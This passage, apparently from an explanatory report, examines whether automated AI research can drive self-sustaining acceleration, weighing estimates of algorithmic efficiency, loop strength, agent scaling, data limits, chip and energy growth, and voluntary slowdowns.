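These differences compound. After three years, a threefold yearly gain cuts the compute needed to 1/27 of the original amount, and a tenfold gain cuts it to 1/1,000. Another estimate is a gain of about sixfold a year, with a range of 1 (no gain) to 50. For followers catching up with an ability that a leader already has, estimates range from 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

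The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Pre-training loss doesn't measure the gains from RL and longer reasoning. Analysts also have to guess how much compute went into most models since 2024, and guessing a third of the true figure makes a new model look three times as efficient as it is. Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the ability is possible and can train on the leader's output. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, this can multiply a small company's compute several times over. The developer of the best model has neither advantage, so the lower estimates are a better guide to whether the frontier will plateau.

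Some efficiency gains have a hard limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a program runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, better code can at most double the program's speed. Improving one part of a process can also stop making much difference. If two steps each take half the compute, cutting the first step's compute a hundredfold reduces the total by 49.5%, and eliminating that step reduces it by 50%, so nearly all further savings must come from the second step. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of training it is good at and is then held back by the other parts.

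### When AI does the research

Better algorithms produce better models, which can help find further algorithms. But researchers tend to use the easiest ideas first, so each improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Suppose efficiency doubles in a year, and each further doubling takes 50% more work than the one before. If each doubling produces models that speed up research by another 30%, the next doubling takes 1.5/1.3 years, or about 14 months, and the one after takes 16. If the speedup is 80%, the next doubling takes 10 months and the one after takes a little over 8. Cunningham and colleagues call the second case self-sustaining acceleration, because it needs no additional people or chips.

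Mathematically, the second series fits an infinite number of doublings into six years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such growth requires the time for each pass through the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. A pass that includes a full training run can't become that short while those runs take months, as GPT-6 Astra's reportedly did. Growth could still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

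Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three ratios:

s = a × b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The ratio b is the percentage gain in effective research effort from a 1% gain in AI capability, and c is the percentage gain in capability from a 1% gain in efficiency. Their product, s, is the strength of the loop.

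A loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up progress. If people and chips contribute 1% of growth, the loop adds s%, that addition brings s² more, and so on. The total is

1 / (1 − s)

times the growth that people and chips would produce alone. This describes growth once it has settled down, so it gives only a rough idea of the effect at any moment.

| Estimate | Strength of the loop, s | Growth relative to no loop |
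|---|---|---|
| Naam: 5 to 10 times too weak | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues: 9% against the required 15% | 0.6 | 2.5 times |

The first row comes from Naam, who calculated in September 2026 that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The second comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who calculate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers imply a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared.

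Much of the gap between the two rows may come from how AI's help with research is measured. A gain of 9% per point compounds to 3.6 times the research productivity over 15 points, which is roughly a year's progress on the index. That is a large increase to infer from engineers' reports. Naam prefers measures of output, such as the number of experiments OpenAI ran per researcher, which rose only 1.6-fold. If research productivity rose by that much over 15 points, the gain would be about 3% per point, and the loop would need to be four or five times stronger.

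Neither estimate is precise. Two members of Cunningham's team, writing for METR (2026), call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The team also thinks the loop has been getting stronger.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that economists have found declining research productivity across a range of industries, even as research effort rose. Progress can still speed up as problems get harder, if the capacity for work grows faster than the difficulty. But if s is below 1, something outside the loop has to keep adding capacity, or progress will gradually slow.

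### Losses inside the loop

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI already improves AI but expects friction to weaken the effect. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) lists three requirements for a runaway loop. Models must be able to keep improving themselves, each round must bring a larger gain than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it continues. Lambert thinks the growing complexity of AI development will undermine all three.

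His main example is that agents do well when they have one number to improve, such as the loss on a test set. But a lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful, and good researchers have to make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. Lambert thinks more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They note that many observers think such agents reach only the low-hanging fruit. Agents with that limit would make a burst of easy discoveries and then slow down, unless each new model could make harder ones.

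Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Linear progress would not be a plateau on the Epoch index, which was already rising by a fairly steady number of points a year, but it would be a drastic slowdown on a chart of time horizons in hours.

By October, Lambert (2026) was more specific. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, he predicts that AI agents will bring the efficiency of running models close to the hardware's limits within a few years. Speed and cost are easy to measure, which makes them good targets for automation. He also thinks it reasonable to expect automated research on model design and pre-training data selection in two to three years, but he doesn't expect this to make models dramatically different in nature. Further large savings would have to come from designing chips and models together, which takes longer.

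### What the developers measure

The simplest measure is how much code AI writes. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company published in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's staff also merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

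Eight times as much code produces less than eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. METR (2026) estimated the effect with standard economic models. If researchers previously spent half their time coding, one model gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. All the models METR tried gave more than 2 times the output. However, they assume that AI's code is as good and concise as the code people wrote before, and AI can easily write ten lines where a person would have written five.

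Self-reported gains are higher still. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence, Infobae reports. People answered with little thought, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Naam points out that Anthropic's own chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completing none autonomously.

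METR's overall finding, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, is better evidence because it is based on results. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. On that estimate, AI alone would have sped up progress about 1.8 times, which corresponds to a loop strength of roughly 0.4. So the pace could double even if the loop can't sustain itself. The finding also suggests that Naam's estimate is too low for Anthropic, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

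But the finding may not hold for the whole industry. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

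The company's public statements were also less exact than its private ones. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

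Anthropic had commercial reasons to care how these findings looked. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that the study came out shortly before the company's share offering, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

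### Thousands of agents at once

A company with an automated researcher could run many copies of it. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often assume that the extra copies would speed up research greatly. Naam cites one model in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, and another in which doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

He argues that the measured returns are much lower. At OpenAI, the number of tokens used per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew 1.6-fold. If output follows a power of the input, that implies an exponent of about 0.1:

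| Exponent | Input needed to double the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times |

The comparison is rough because experiments need GPUs as well as ideas. If each researcher had only slightly more computing power for experiments, no number of extra tokens could have greatly increased how many experiments they ran. The experiments may also have become larger or better chosen.

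Naam claims more broadly that additional agents mostly help finish work sooner and do much less to solve harder problems. Chance alone would produce this pattern, because running independent copies of a model is like having one model try repeatedly. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 100,000 copies are almost certain to solve it, and adding more makes almost no difference. Extra copies also don't help if the model never has the necessary idea.

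The most impressive counterexample is OpenAI's reported proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, or roughly a century of work for a single agent. So a large group can do something that mathematicians had failed to do. But it's unclear from the result how much the last 9,000 agents added. Mathematics also suits this approach unusually well because a checker can pick out one correct proof from thousands of failures. Naam concedes that there is less experimental data on large groups than he would like.

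### Research skills that no program can check

The loop may also need data developers don't have. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, told Transformer that AI research depends on skills people learn from experience, such as choosing promising experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge has never been written down, and some of it depends on studies nobody has done yet.

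Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that collecting enough recordings would take months, that the first attempt to train on them would fail, and that such delays would stretch the takeoff over several more years. Peter McIntyre sees a similar shortage today. His company builds RL environments for AI developers and needs experts in attacking AI systems to design the tasks, but the supply of such experts is limited. He warns that building environments too quickly would "just produce slop".

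Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, replies that a better learning algorithm could make most of this data unnecessary. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so learning from little data is possible. An automated researcher could look for such an algorithm in digital environments, where tests take few resources, and then use it to learn law or medicine. Developers also spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects "the market economy will find a way".

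His argument shows that a far more efficient learner can exist, but not that today's models can find one, and Reed thinks an automated researcher would be weakest at discovering new paradigms. Cunningham and colleagues describe an intermediate outcome in which AI becomes much better at mathematics, coding and improving algorithms, while the abilities that matter to the wider economy improve no faster than before. In that case, the research loop could run quickly while AI's legal abilities still lagged.

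### Money, chips and electricity

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Staff numbers at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The added chips and staff support the research loop as well as the training runs. In 2024, final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute.

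Running the AI assistants also takes compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic. But Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a reply by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that every leading developer has also hugely increased its inference compute, which powers much of the coding, analysis and data generation. The speed-up from AI may therefore depend on continued spending.

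That spending can't grow at recent rates for long. If companies buy $500 billion of AI chips this year and the compute a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold each year, spending would have to grow about 2.4-fold annually for compute purchases to grow 3.3-fold. Spending would reach $6.6 trillion in three years, roughly a fifth of the annual output of the United States. Starting from half as much would delay that by only ten months. Electricity use would also grow about 2.4-fold a year if chips did 1.4 times as much work per unit of energy each year. A developer that needs 1 gigawatt today would then need 13 in three years, about the output of 13 large nuclear reactors.

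Better AI could pay for some of this growth, because a company with a more capable model earns more and can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues say this is plainly happening already. But the present pace could continue for many years only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

Slower growth in chips would not stop progress, because algorithms would still improve. The next table assumes that capability rises by the same amount each time the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold, and that this efficiency currently triples every year. The last column shows the case where half of the efficiency gains depend on more compute for experiments and larger models.

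| Yearly growth in chips | Pace of progress if efficiency still triples | Pace if half of the efficiency gains depend on chip growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 66% | 50% |
| None | 48% | 24% |

The last column may be more accurate, since algorithmic progress has historically accompanied growth in compute. Either way, if chip growth fell to 1.5 times a year and stayed there, progress would plateau unless AI research sped up enough to compensate.

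### When developers choose to slow down

People could also decide to slow progress. In June 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September and urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Developers also paused some training and held back some models that year.

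Holding back models can make progress look slower on public charts without slowing the underlying research. METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October. Suppose a developer's best internal model gains 15 points a year on an index, and the delay before release grows from 2 months to 8 over a year. The public models then gain only six months' worth of progress, or 7.5 points, and an outsider would see the pace halve. If the delay stays at 8 months, the public pace returns to 15 points the following year.

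A pause in training slows research, but part of the loss may be temporary. If the supply of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a developer that stops for six months can resume with 1.8 times as much hardware. A permanent legal limit on training, however, could cause a real plateau even if no technical limit had been reached. A curve fitted to the results would look the same whether the limit was legal or technical. To tell which it was, outsiders need to know what developers' internal models can do and how much compute the companies chose not to use.
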